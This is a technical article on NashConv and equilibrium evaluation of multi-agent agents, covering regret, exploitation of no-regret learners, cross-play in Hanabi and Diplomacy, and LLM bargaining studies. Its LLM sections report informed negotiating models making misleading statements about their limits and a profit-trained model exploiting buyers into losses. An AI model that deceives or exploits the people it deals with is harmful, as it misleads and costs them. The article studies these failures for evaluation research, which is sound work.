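The buyer follows the same policy in both rows. Each row is an equilibrium of its own game, up to the smallest price step, so NashConv is zero in both. The total is higher with the informed seller because buyers who value the item at less than 5 also get it, but the seller keeps nearly all of the gain.

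Because NashConv is zero in the original game, no uninformed seller can earn more than 2.5 from this buyer. The informed seller earns almost twice as much because it can base its price on the buyer's value, which no policy in the original game could do. If we score the original pair in the informed game, NashConv rises from 0 to almost 2.5, although both players behave the same way.

The buyer could protect itself by refusing any price above half its value. An informed seller would then charge exactly half, and each player would get 2.5 on average. An uninformed seller would do best by lowering its price to 2.5, which would give the buyer the same expected surplus of 2.5. But this second pair of strategies has a NashConv of about 0.31 in the uninformed game, because the buyer turns down a price of 2.5 whenever its value is between 2.5 and 5. Training that minimised NashConv in that game would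 remove the refusals that protect the buyer from informed sellers. The protection depends on the seller adapting, since this buyer would almost never buy from a seller who kept charging 5.

### Regret and deviation gain

A partner can also profit from knowing how an agent learns. Many learning algorithms aim for low regret, which Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines over n rounds as

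Average regret = (1/n) × (total payoff of the best single action in hindsight − total payoff received)

The calculation holds the partner's moves fixed. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret falls to zero over time, whatever the partner does. A common example is multiplicative weights, which makes an action exponentially more likely the higher its total payoff would have been so far. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline's bound implies that the algorithm's expected average regret is at most 0.017 after 10,000 rounds if its learning rate is set for that number of rounds.

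Regret and deviation gain both measure what a player could have gained by playing differently while its partner's moves stayed the same. When two players repeat the same policies every round, each player's average regret approaches its deviation gain in the one-round game. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) covers the case where policies change. If neither player's average regret exceeds ε, their average play is an equilibrium to within ε. This equilibrium is looser than a Nash equilibrium because the players' moves may be correlated.

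Regret also ignores how the partner would have reacted. An agent that always cooperates with Godfather in the repeated prisoner's dilemma earns 3 per round. Its average regret is 2, because defecting would have earned 5 if Godfather had kept cooperating. A no-regret learner must eventually defect in almost every round of this game, since each act of cooperation adds 1 or 2 to its regret.

Swap regret is a stricter test. For each action the player chose, it checks whether some other action would have given a higher payoff in the same rounds. An algorithm can have no regret overall and still have high swap regret.

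### Exploiting a no-regret learner

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a repeated game between a no-regret learner and an "optimiser" that plans around the learner's behaviour. Unlike a leader, an optimiser may change its policy during the game.

The first result is that the optimiser can average about its Stackelberg value, the most a leader can get from a best-responding follower. To do so, the optimiser repeats the best commitment in every round, adjusted slightly so that the learner has only one best response. Any other choice adds to the learner's regret, so these become rare. The proof assumes that the learner has no action that another action always equals or beats.

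In constant-sum games, the optimiser cannot do better than this. The learner earns about as much as it would by best-responding to the optimiser's average policy, and the optimiser loses whatever the learner earns. The same limit applies in any game where the learner has only two actions. In chicken, for example, no partner can average more than 3.5 against a no-regret learner in the long run, however much it knows, and Bully already comes close to that.

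With three actions, the optimiser can sometimes do much better. Deng and colleagues give this example, in which the optimiser chooses the row. The 0.01 stands for a small bonus that they adjust to suit the learner's algorithm.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants to reach bottom and right, but a follower who expects bottom will choose middle. A leader that commits to bottom more than half the time gets −2, and one that commits to it half the time or less has an expected payoff of at most 0, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

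The optimiser can beat this against a mean-based learner, which rarely chooses an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best. Multiplicative weights and several other standard algorithms are mean-based. The simplest case is a learner that always picks the action with the best total so far and breaks ties in the optimiser's favour. The optimiser plays top for 500 rounds, then bottom for 500.

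| Rounds | Optimiser | Learner | Optimiser's payoff | What left, middle and right would have paid in total by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 5, −500, 0 |
| 501–505 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −495, 0 |
| 506–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 990 | −495, 0, 0 |

Middle is the learner's best response throughout the second half, but its payoffs in the first half were so low that it needs the entire second half to catch up. In the meantime, the learner plays Right. The optimiser averages 0.99 per round instead of 0.

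The learner's total payoff is 0, and always playing middle or always playing right would also have scored 0, so it has no regret. Its swap regret is 495, because middle would have scored 1 in each of the 495 rounds when it chose right. This simple learner can have high regret against other opponents, but Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan works against no-regret mean-based algorithms.

A NashConv test after round 500 would have given no warning, because the players had settled on top and left, which is an equilibrium of the one-round game. Scoring the entire 1,000-round game would reveal the problem, since the learner could have gained 505 by choosing left in the first half and middle in the second. But the evaluator would have to pair the learner with this particular optimiser.

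### Swap regret as a limit

Deng and colleagues prove that in any game, an optimiser facing a learner with no swap regret cannot average more than its Stackelberg value. In the rounds where such a learner chose the action right, right must be close to a best response to the optimiser's average policy over those rounds. The optimiser could therefore have committed to that average policy and received about the same payoff, and no commitment gives it more than its Stackelberg value. The same argument applies to the rounds where the learner chose any other action.

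*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) strengthens the case for no-swap-regret learners. It proves that for any algorithm whose average swap regret can stay above zero, a no-swap-regret algorithm would earn more than that algorithm against some optimiser. But a learner can limit its partner's payoff without earning a good one itself, as Bully's partner in chicken shows.

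Brown and colleagues find that when two players both use no-swap-regret algorithms, in almost every game without an equilibrium in fixed actions, at least one of them would do better by switching to its best commitment. The Aumann-Maschler game has no such equilibrium, and two no-swap-regret learners would average its equilibrium payoffs, 2/3 for the row player and 1/2 for the column player. If the row player instead committed to top just under half the time, the column player would learn to choose left, and the row player would average almost 1. The column player could likewise get almost 2/3 by committing to left just over a third of the time, and neither commitment would leave the other player worse off.

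The learners' average policies have a NashConv near zero in the one-round game, but each player could gain by changing how it plays the repeated game. Zero-sum games are an exception because their Stackelberg value equals the equilibrium payoff.

### Selling to a learning buyer

A seller who knows how a buyer learns may not need to know the buyer's value. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a buyer whose value changes at random from round to round. The buyer uses a mean-based algorithm and keeps a separate record for each possible value.

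In one example, the buyer's value is 0.25 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. The best fixed price earns the seller 0.25 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. Suppose the seller instead accepts only bids of 0, which never win, and bids of 1, which always win. The buyer pays nothing for winning in the first 600 rounds and pays 1 for each win after that.

| Buyer's value | Gain per round while free | Loss per round afterwards | Result |
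|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Buys throughout |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Buys throughout |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Stops after round 800 |

The buyer keeps bidding 1 as long as that bid's total payoff is above zero, even when each new purchase loses money. The seller earns 400 instead of 300, with 200 coming from rounds 601 to 800, when the buyer always buys, and 200 from the last 400 rounds, when it buys half the time.

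With more bids and carefully timed free periods, the seller can take almost all of the buyer's average value, which would be nearly 600 here. The same schedule works for any distribution of values. Against the earlier buyer with values between 0 and 10, such a seller could earn close to 5 per round, about as much as if it could see every value. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

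The trick works only if the buyer considers bids above its own value, which it has no reason to do in an ordinary auction. But even if the buyer never overbids, the seller in this example can earn 350 by starting with a high minimum bid and lowering it later.

Braverman and colleagues also describe a defence. A buyer with a value of 0.5 would have done better by behaving as it does at a value of 0.25, since it would then have stopped after round 800. They construct an algorithm that also has no regret relative to such alternatives, and prove that a seller facing it can earn no more in the long run than with the best fixed price.

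### What limits the losses

A no-regret learner still earns at least about its security level on average. Whatever the partner does, the best single action in hindsight would have earned at least that much, and the learner does almost as well as that action. The learner in Deng and colleagues' example received exactly its security level of 0. A buyer's security level is also 0, because it can always decline to buy, so the guarantee holds even if the seller takes the entire surplus.

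The guarantee is also only approximate over a limited number of rounds, even in zero-sum games. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) analyses an optimiser that exploits the delay in multiplicative weights. In matching pennies, the optimiser can alternate between heads and tails. After each heads, the learner favours the reply to heads, but the optimiser then plays tails. After the tails, the learner plays both sides with equal probability again. With a learning rate of η, the optimiser gains tanh(η) in every second round. For η = 0.1 this is about 0.05 per round, in a game whose value is 0. Learners set up for long games use smaller learning rates, which reduces the gain per round.

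Assos and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best plan against a learner that best-responds to past play in general-sum games. This does not rule out efficiently finding a good plan that falls slightly short of the best, and the plans in the examples above are very simple.

#### Several learners

An optimiser facing more than one learner may get less than its Stackelberg value. D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, gives an example in which two learners each get 1 if they coordinate on either of two outcomes, while the optimiser gets 1 at the first outcome and 0 at the second. The learners may settle on the second outcome from the start, and neither will have any regret. The optimiser has only one action, so it cannot push them towards the first.

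In a second example, the optimiser gets 0 at every equilibrium between the learners. But the learners can cycle through a pattern that on average gives each of them 2/3 and the optimiser −1/3, and they still have no regret. D'Andrea proves a weaker guarantee that allows for such correlated play.

The learners also lose some protection. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers independent sellers on a marketplace whose owner knows more than any of them. Even if every seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may profit by changing its policy over time to steer the group. The paper constructs algorithms that jointly prevent this, but they must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. It also proves that no efficient alternative with low regret exists for all games unless finding Nash equilibria is easier than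 researchers believe.

### Experiments with language models

These results concern idealised learners, but language models can behave somewhat like them. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) tested pre-trained models in repeated games, including 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. Average regret fell over time in every type of game, often below that of standard no-regret algorithms. Low regret would not by itself protect such a model from an optimiser, as the mean-based learners show. Freezing the model's weights may not help, because the model can still respond to earlier moves in its prompt.

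Garcia Segura and colleagues provide the clearest case of one language model steering another's learning. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting, but when one model was a shaper, which steers its partner's learning, it averaged 3.96 per round and its partner averaged 0.10. The shaper first cooperated much less, then just often enough to keep its partner cooperating, and finally less again. It averaged at least 3.95 whether its partner initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

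In matching pennies, the shaper averaged 0.99 and its partner −0.99, while two ordinary learners stayed close to 0. Against a no-regret learner, the shaper could average at most 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0 in matching pennies in the long run, so neither result would have been possible. The partner's training method therefore left it more exposed than a no-regret learner would be. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of earlier play did not reproduce the effect, so the shaper's advantage came from training across its partner's updates. Larger models may be harder to steer, or better at steering, than the small one in these experiments.

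#### Private information in bargaining

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models bargained against copies of themselves over everyday goods. Each side had a limit, the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would accept. In some trials, one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own and the range containing its partner's. Standard theory predicts that the informed side will capture most of the surplus, but the uninformed side got more with all five models. Uninformed buyers got 58–70%, and uninformed sellers got 62–68%.

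The uninformed agents opened with offers beyond their partner's true limit in about two thirds of trials, compared with 5–7% when both sides knew both limits. Their ignorance acted like a commitment to a tough position. The informed agents made misleading statements about their limits, but they also made less demanding opening offers and conceded more than they did when both sides were informed.

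Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a similar pattern when models negotiated ten terms of a car sale. They gave some agents a ranked list of their partner's priorities. In their reasoning, the agents identified those priorities early and accurately, but they often conceded on them without getting much in return. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's payoff rose and the seller's fell. The final terms depended much more on the first price proposed than on what the agents valued.

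Other differences between agents can matter more than differences in information. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer with private information about demand bargained with an uninformed seller. Which company made a model was a better predictor of who got more of the surplus than the model's capability ranking. The prompt's instructions about how patient to be had the strongest influence, accounting for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents divided the surplus.

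Informed partners could still be harmful. An informed seller that leaves most of the surplus to the buyer is probably far from a best response, so further training could make it much more dangerous. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested this by training a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit. With one training method, the informed seller pushed the average price above an untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer bought at a loss. It could have avoided this by refusing to trade. Testing the buyer only against untrained sellers would have made it look much safer than it was. The larger models might respond differently to training, since Qwen3-8B had not shown the usual advantage for the uninformed side beforehand.

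## Partners trained to a different equilibrium

Two agents can each come from a profile with a NashConv of zero and still do badly together, because their training led to different equilibria. Suppose two players want to meet but prefer different venues:

| | Café | Park |
|---|---|---|
| **Café** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Park** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

One training run might settle on the café and another on the park. Both runs have a NashConv of zero, because a player who went elsewhere alone would get nothing. But if we pair the row player from one run with the column player from the other, they miss each other:

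| Row player from | Column player from | Payoffs | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café run | Café run | 2, 1 | 0 |
| Park run | Park run | 1, 2 | 0 |
| Café run | Park run | 0, 0 | 2 |
| Park run | Café run | 0, 0 | 4 |

Each player could have guaranteed itself an average of 2/3 by going to its less preferred venue two thirds of the time. An evaluator could detect the mismatch by computing NashConv for the new pair, but the zeros from training apply only to the original pairs.

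Ganzfried and colleagues discuss almost the same game, usually called battle of the sexes. They point out that a player who knows all the equilibria still doesn't know which one its partner will follow. A shared signal can help players coordinate. *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a traffic light at a junction. In the café-or-park game, a public coin toss could send both players to the café on heads and the park on tails, for an average of 1.5 each. But agents trained separately would also have to learn the same meaning for heads.

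Researchers look for such mismatches by comparing self-play, where agents play with partners from their own training run, with cross-play, where they play with partners from other runs. If half of all runs settled on each venue, the players' combined payoff would average 3 in self-play and 1.5 in cross-play, although every run had a NashConv of zero.

### Joint-policy correlation

In a laser tag experiment by Lanctot and colleagues, agents scored less when they swapped partners between training runs with different random seeds. The researchers measured this loss using joint-policy correlation. They had the first player from each run play 100 episodes with the second player from every run. If D is the average combined score of pairs that trained together and O is the average for all other pairs, the proportional loss is (D − O) / D.

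In laser tag, a tagged agent loses no points, so a pair that keeps finding and tagging each other gets a high combined score. Lanctot and colleagues also used gathering, in which agents collect apples, and pathfind, in which both agents get a point once both have reached their destinations.

| Task | Loss with an unfamiliar partner | Loss after training against mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 34.2% | 5.5% |
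| Laser tag, medium map | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, large map | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 2.2% | None |

(The average scores they list for the medium map imply losses of about 61% and 13%, so those two figures may be slightly off.)

The losses were almost zero in gathering and pathfind, presumably because those agents did not need to coordinate. In laser tag, the losses were larger on larger maps, where agents could see less of what their partner was doing.

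The last column shows results for agents that each learned against a random mixture of other policies instead of a single partner. On the large map, this training raised the average score with unfamiliar partners from 5.71 to 15.90, while the score with familiar partners fell only from 20.15 to 18.72. Lanctot and colleagues ensured that every policy in the mixture appeared some of the time. They warned that in a general-sum game, an agent trained only against an equilibrium of the existing policies would overfit to it.

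Since they did not select these agents for a low NashConv, the experiment is not a direct test of the score.

### Hanabi

Experiments with the cooperative card game Hanabi come closer to a direct test. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they give hints to help each other play cards in the right order. They share a score of at most 25, so if a two-player team averages 24, neither player can gain more than 1 point on average by changing policy, and NashConv is at most 2.

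In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with a leading method of the time, varying the random seed and the neural network design. The agents averaged 23.97 in self-play, so their average NashConv was at most 2.06. In cross-play they averaged only 2.52, because they had developed private codes that other agents misread. For example, one agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took this as an instruction to play the second card.

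Other-Play, the method Hu and colleagues proposed, makes such codes useless during training. It looks for a pair of policies π₁ and π₂ that maximises

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the shared payoff and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping the colours of the cards. An agent cannot rely on blue meaning "discard" if its partner may see blue as red.

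Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and get a payoff only if they choose the same one. The payoff is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A pair trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, but two agents trained separately will match only a ninth of the time, for an average payoff of 0.11. Agents trained with Other-Play choose the tenth lever, the only one with a different payoff, and get 0.9 with any partner trained the same way. NashConv is zero for any pair that always pulls the same lever, whichever lever it is.

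In Hanabi, Other-Play greatly improved cross-play with almost no change in self-play. It worked best in combination with an extra training task, predicting which cards a player could safely play:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The improvement also held with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a standard self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the first and 9.15 with the second.

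Other-Play removes only the codes that depend on symmetries its designers have listed, so agents can still invent others. With three players, Other-Play's average score fell from 23.98 in self-play to 17.36 in cross-play, according to *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). The basic version of that paper's method had almost no gap between the two, but scored lower in self-play, at 20.52.

#### Newer results

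More recent work has nearly closed the gap in Hanabi with a much simpler change. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used a standard learning algorithm that gives agents a bonus for some randomness during training. They increased this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05, or to 0.08 with five players. After training, the agents always chose their most likely action.

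| Players | Small bonus: self-play | Small bonus: cross-play | Large bonus: self-play | Large bonus: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the self-play scores imply an average NashConv of at most 0.98 for the small bonus and 1.04 for the large one. These upper bounds are almost the same, although only one group of agents worked well with partners they hadn't trained with. With four players and the small bonus, NashConv was at most 1.64 on average, while cross-play teams scored almost nothing.

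Forkel and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of this training, a large enough bonus leads to the same policies from any starting point, but those policies may be poor. In one of their examples, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. A correct guess is worth 10 and a wrong one −10. Alice can send a signal whose meaning the two must have agreed on, give up some payoff to show Bob the animal, or end the game for a payoff of 1.

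If showing the animal deducts 3 from the total, a suitable bonus leads Alice to show it, and the total is 7. If showing it deducts 8, the total would still be 2, but agents trained with a large bonus end the game for 1. During training, Alice cannot count on Bob to guess correctly even after he sees the animal, so a deduction of 8 seems too risky. Something similar may have happened in Yokai, another cooperative game, where the gap closed only when the bonus was too large for the agents to learn effectively.

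Agents from two developers will probably differ in more than their random seeds. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of code differences by training Other-Play agents for Yokai with 22 versions of the code. They kept the 11 versions that did well enough in self-play. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so changing the code did no noticeable extra harm. The study covered only one game and Other-Play training, and a partner trained with another method could be harder to work with.

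### Diplomacy

Rivals can also depend on each other's conventions. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They move at the same time, and a unit can support another's attack only if their orders match. Two players may both benefit from attacking a third, but they have to agree on which unit attacks and which supports it. The no-press version allows no messages, so players have to rely on shared conventions.

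Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent, DORA, without human games. On each turn, DORA approximates an equilibrium among a set of promising moves. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it beat top human players with an average score of 78%, after an adjustment to reduce the effect of luck.

They then trained it twice for the seven-player game and placed one copy of each resulting agent among six copies of the other. An agent as good as its opponents would score a seventh, or 14.3%. They ran the same test with SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games, and with an agent that first learned from human games and then trained by a method similar to DORA's.

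| Single agent | Its six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |

The agents from the two DORA runs each did badly among copies of the other. A difference in strength alone doesn't explain this, because the stronger agent should have done well among copies of the weaker one. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that the runs had probably reached different, incompatible equilibria. The agent that started from human games seems to have reached an equilibrium closer to human play, since it did very well among SearchBots and very badly among DORAs.

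However, these agents may not have been close to an equilibrium. In the two-player game, an opponent trained to beat DORA scored 85.8% against DORA's strongest version, so the training method does not guarantee a low NashConv. As with laser tag, the evidence is mainly about whether agents depend on familiar partners.

A follow-up, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), notes that DORA plays poorly with agents other than itself. The paper's method keeps a learning agent close to a policy that imitates people. This is a sensible way to choose an equilibrium if the agent will play with people, but it requires records of how they play.

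### Partners who disagree about what is fair

Hanabi players want the same outcome, but players in the meeting game also disagree about which equilibrium is better. Choosing the one with the highest total payoff doesn't settle the disagreement, because the total is 3 at both venues.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) studied games of this kind with agents trained to cooperate. In a repeated, asymmetric version of the meeting game, agents that shared a criterion for judging which outcomes were best for the group did slightly worse in cross-play than in self-play, while agents with different criteria did much worse. In games with only one cooperative equilibrium, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents usually still cooperated. Choosing an equilibrium by its welfare therefore helps agents from different developers only if the developers measure welfare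 in compatible ways.

Language models can also behave very differently with a new partner. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes cross-play between four models in several classic games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with each other. When any of them met the smallest model, which usually defected, both players ended up defecting. Both patterns weakened when the models reasoned step by step before choosing.

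The paper's measure of distance from equilibrium was 2.00 for pairs of larger models and about 0.08 for the mixed pairs. The mixed pairs were much closer to equilibrium, although mutual defection gives both players a lower payoff than mutual cooperation. An evaluator who saw only this measure might conclude that the larger models had improved when paired with the smallest one.

### Different solvers in zero-sum games

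Two-player zero-sum games can also have many equilibria. Suppose we give each player in matching pennies a third action that always pays both players 0. A player can use this action any fraction of the time without becoming exploitable, as long as they play heads and tails equally often otherwise.

Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, found that the algorithm affects which of these equilibria is reached. In two-player Kuhn poker, R-NaD converged to an equilibrium in which the first player bluffs 18% of the time, while CFR+, a standard poker algorithm, converged to one with about 7%. Leal also ran both algorithms on 180 randomly generated games. In the 162 games where both converged, R-NaD always reached the most random equilibrium, while CFR+ reached a less random one 94% of the time. Both algorithms were deterministic, so random seeds cannot explain the difference, and running CFR+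 for longer did not bring it closer to R-NaD's equilibrium.

Pairing an R-NaD player with a CFR+ player would still do no harm, because equilibria in these games are interchangeable and the payoffs would be the same as at either equilibrium.

The choice of solver matters only when an opponent makes mistakes. In Kuhn poker, the payoffs of the R-NaD and CFR+ equilibria differed by at most 0.018 per hand against the flawed opponents that Leal tried. This is small in absolute terms, but the game's value is only about −0.056. R-NaD's equilibrium did better against every flawed opponent in Kuhn poker, while CFR+'s did better against 17 of 25 opponents in each of two simpler games.

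Leal did not test general-sum games. If solvers similarly tend toward particular equilibria in those games, two developers who used different algorithms for the meeting game could reliably produce agents that fail to meet each other, even though each developer's own agents met in every test.

### When an equilibrium agent does well anyway

An agent that follows an equilibrium can still do well against unfamiliar opponents. In an experiment by Ganzfried and colleagues with three-player Kuhn poker, the equilibrium agent finished ahead of ten agents from a class project. Some of these opponents used neural networks or fixed rules, while others tried to model the other players.

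This game has infinitely many equilibria, so the agent could have faced the same mismatch as the players in the meeting game. Ganzfried and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing an equilibrium with the best worst-case payoff when the other players follow any equilibria from the same known family. Several equilibria shared this property, and the two that the team tested gave almost identical results.

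The opponents' weaknesses also helped the equilibrium agent. One class agent lost about 956,000 chips, more than half of all the losses in the experiment. The equilibrium agent's success therefore shows that it could profit against opponents of mixed skill, but not that two skilled opponents could not have hurt it.

Poker also gives players little reason to develop conventions with each other, because they win chips from one another and can bet well without matching another player's move. MacQueen and Wright's guarantee for games close to a collection of two-player constant-sum games may apply to poker. It limits how vulnerable a policy learned through self-play can be to new opponents, and it covers any algorithm that has no regret in the long run. The meeting game is far from constant-sum, so the guarantee offers no reassurance there.

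Separate training runs may reach compatible behaviour even when agents have to coordinate. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that simulated driving agents from five training runs had similar success rates and drove about as realistically in cross-play as in self-play. This may be because roads and lanes already determine many of the choices that Hanabi players have to coordinate through private codes.

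An equilibrium agent is therefore most likely to do well with partners it did not train with when it has little need to match their choices, or when something outside the agents leads them all to the same convention. NashConv does not show whether either condition holds, so an evaluator has to check separately.

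## Scores that are low but not zero

Trained agents rarely reach an exact equilibrium, so researchers usually report a small positive NashConv. Agents with a small score can still behave very differently from any equilibrium, and the score may be small only because the search missed a profitable deviation.

### Approximate equilibria

An ε-equilibrium (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) is a profile in which no player can gain more than ε by changing its own policy. When ε is zero, it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The definition limits the largest deviation gain, whereas NashConv adds the gains up, so with n players:

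largest gain ≤ NashConv ≤ n × largest gain

A NashConv of 0.05 guarantees a 0.05-equilibrium, but a 0.05-equilibrium can have a higher NashConv. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives the example of two players who could each gain 0.03 by changing strategy alone, for a NashConv of 0.06.

Both quantities use average payoffs, so they can be low even when an agent makes rare but serious mistakes. If an agent makes a move that lowers its payoff by 100 once in every 10,000 games, avoiding the mistake would raise its average payoff by only 0.01. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) describes a stricter standard, the ε-well-supported equilibrium, in which players never use an action that is more than ε worse than their best one.

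### Small gains far from any equilibrium

Suppose that a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma got 3.01 instead of 5. Defecting would still give a higher payoff than cooperating, whatever the other player did, so mutual defection would remain the only equilibrium, with payoffs of 1 each. But if both players cooperated, they would get 3 each, and either could gain only 0.01 by defecting alone. Mutual cooperation would therefore have a NashConv of 0.02, even though neither player would be choosing the equilibrium action.

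A strategy profile with a small deviation gain can therefore be far from any equilibrium. *nash equilibrium for sparse games part deux* (2009), a blog post, compares this to finding the roots of a polynomial, since a polynomial can be very close to zero at a point far from any root. The post also quotes an argument for using the deviation gain anyway, that players can easily check whether their own policies are nearly optimal.

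The converse does hold. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) explains that every profile close enough to an exact equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium. Finding a profile close to an exact equilibrium is a separate problem. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) proves that with three or more players, approximating even one equilibrium probability to within any constant below 1/2 is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem.

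Payoffs are also a poor guide to how close policies are to an equilibrium. In the Aumann-Maschler game, the maximin policies earn exactly the equilibrium payoffs but have a NashConv of 1/2.

### A hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

With the usual payoffs, a similar gap appears when the prisoner's dilemma lasts for 100 rounds. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for the rest of the game. A player's best deviation is to defect only in the last round, when the partner can no longer respond. This raises its total payoff from 300 to 302. Defecting in round 99 leaves the total at 300, because the player gets 5 and then 1 instead of 3 twice, and defecting any earlier lowers it.

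Each player's deviation gain is therefore 2 over the whole game, or 0.02 per round, and NashConv is 0.04 per round.

| Both players' policy | Average payoff per round | NashConv, whole game | NashConv per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperate until the other defects | 3 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 400 | 4 |

The first two rows have nearly the same score per round, but the two pairs of players behave in opposite ways, and one pair earns three times as much as the other.

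No exact equilibrium of this game includes any cooperation in actual play. Neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither can expect a reward for cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The infinitely repeated game has no last round, so the same threat can support cooperation at an exact equilibrium. With 100 rounds, cooperation is only an approximate equilibrium, but a player can raise its total payoff by only 0.7% by deviating.

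The conditional cooperators are also fairly safe. Against a partner that defects from the start, such a player scores 99 points, only 1 less than it could guarantee itself. Choosing the profile with the lower NashConv would therefore gain each player at most 1 point in the worst case, but each would score 200 fewer points when both follow the profile.

Making the game longer brings the two scores even closer together. Over 1,000 rounds, the conditional cooperators' NashConv is still 4 in total, but only 0.004 per round. Radner (1980) made the general point in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, which studies firms that compete for a fixed number of periods and accept getting close to their best responses. If the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, they can sustain collusion for much of that time.

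### Why scores from different games are hard to compare

NashConv is measured in the game's payoff units. Multiplying every payoff by ten also multiplies the score by ten, although the players face the same decisions. The score is also a sum over players, so ten players who could each gain 0.01 have a NashConv of 0.1, while two such players have 0.02.

Researchers also scale the total differently. The conditional cooperators score 4 over the whole game, or 0.04 per round. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) halves the total, as OpenSpiel does, while *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) does not.

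Discounting can also shrink a score. Adalat and colleagues prove that in a game of fixed length with a single payoff at the end, discounting multiplies every deviation gain by the same factor. If the game lasts 100 steps and each step reduces the value of later payoffs by 1%, a gain of 0.05 becomes about 0.018.

Dividing by the range of possible payoffs removes the units, but it can give a lower score to a game in which a partner can do far more damage. In the assurance game, a profile where one player cooperates and the other defects has a NashConv of 2. Payoffs range from 0 to 3, so the normalised score is about 0.67. In the earlier version, where a partner's defection also lowers a player's payoff by 100, NashConv is still 2, but payoffs range from −100 to 3 and the normalised score falls to about 0.02.

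Comparing scores within one game is more informative, as long as the scaling stays the same. For example, the score of a player that moves at random shows roughly what counts as high.

### Computing best responses exactly

Computing NashConv requires finding a best response for each player while the other players' policies stay fixed. In a small game, a program can do this exactly by working backwards through the game tree, which contains every possible course of play. Whenever the player has to choose, the program weights the situations the player might be in by how likely they are, given the other players' policies and any chance events, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

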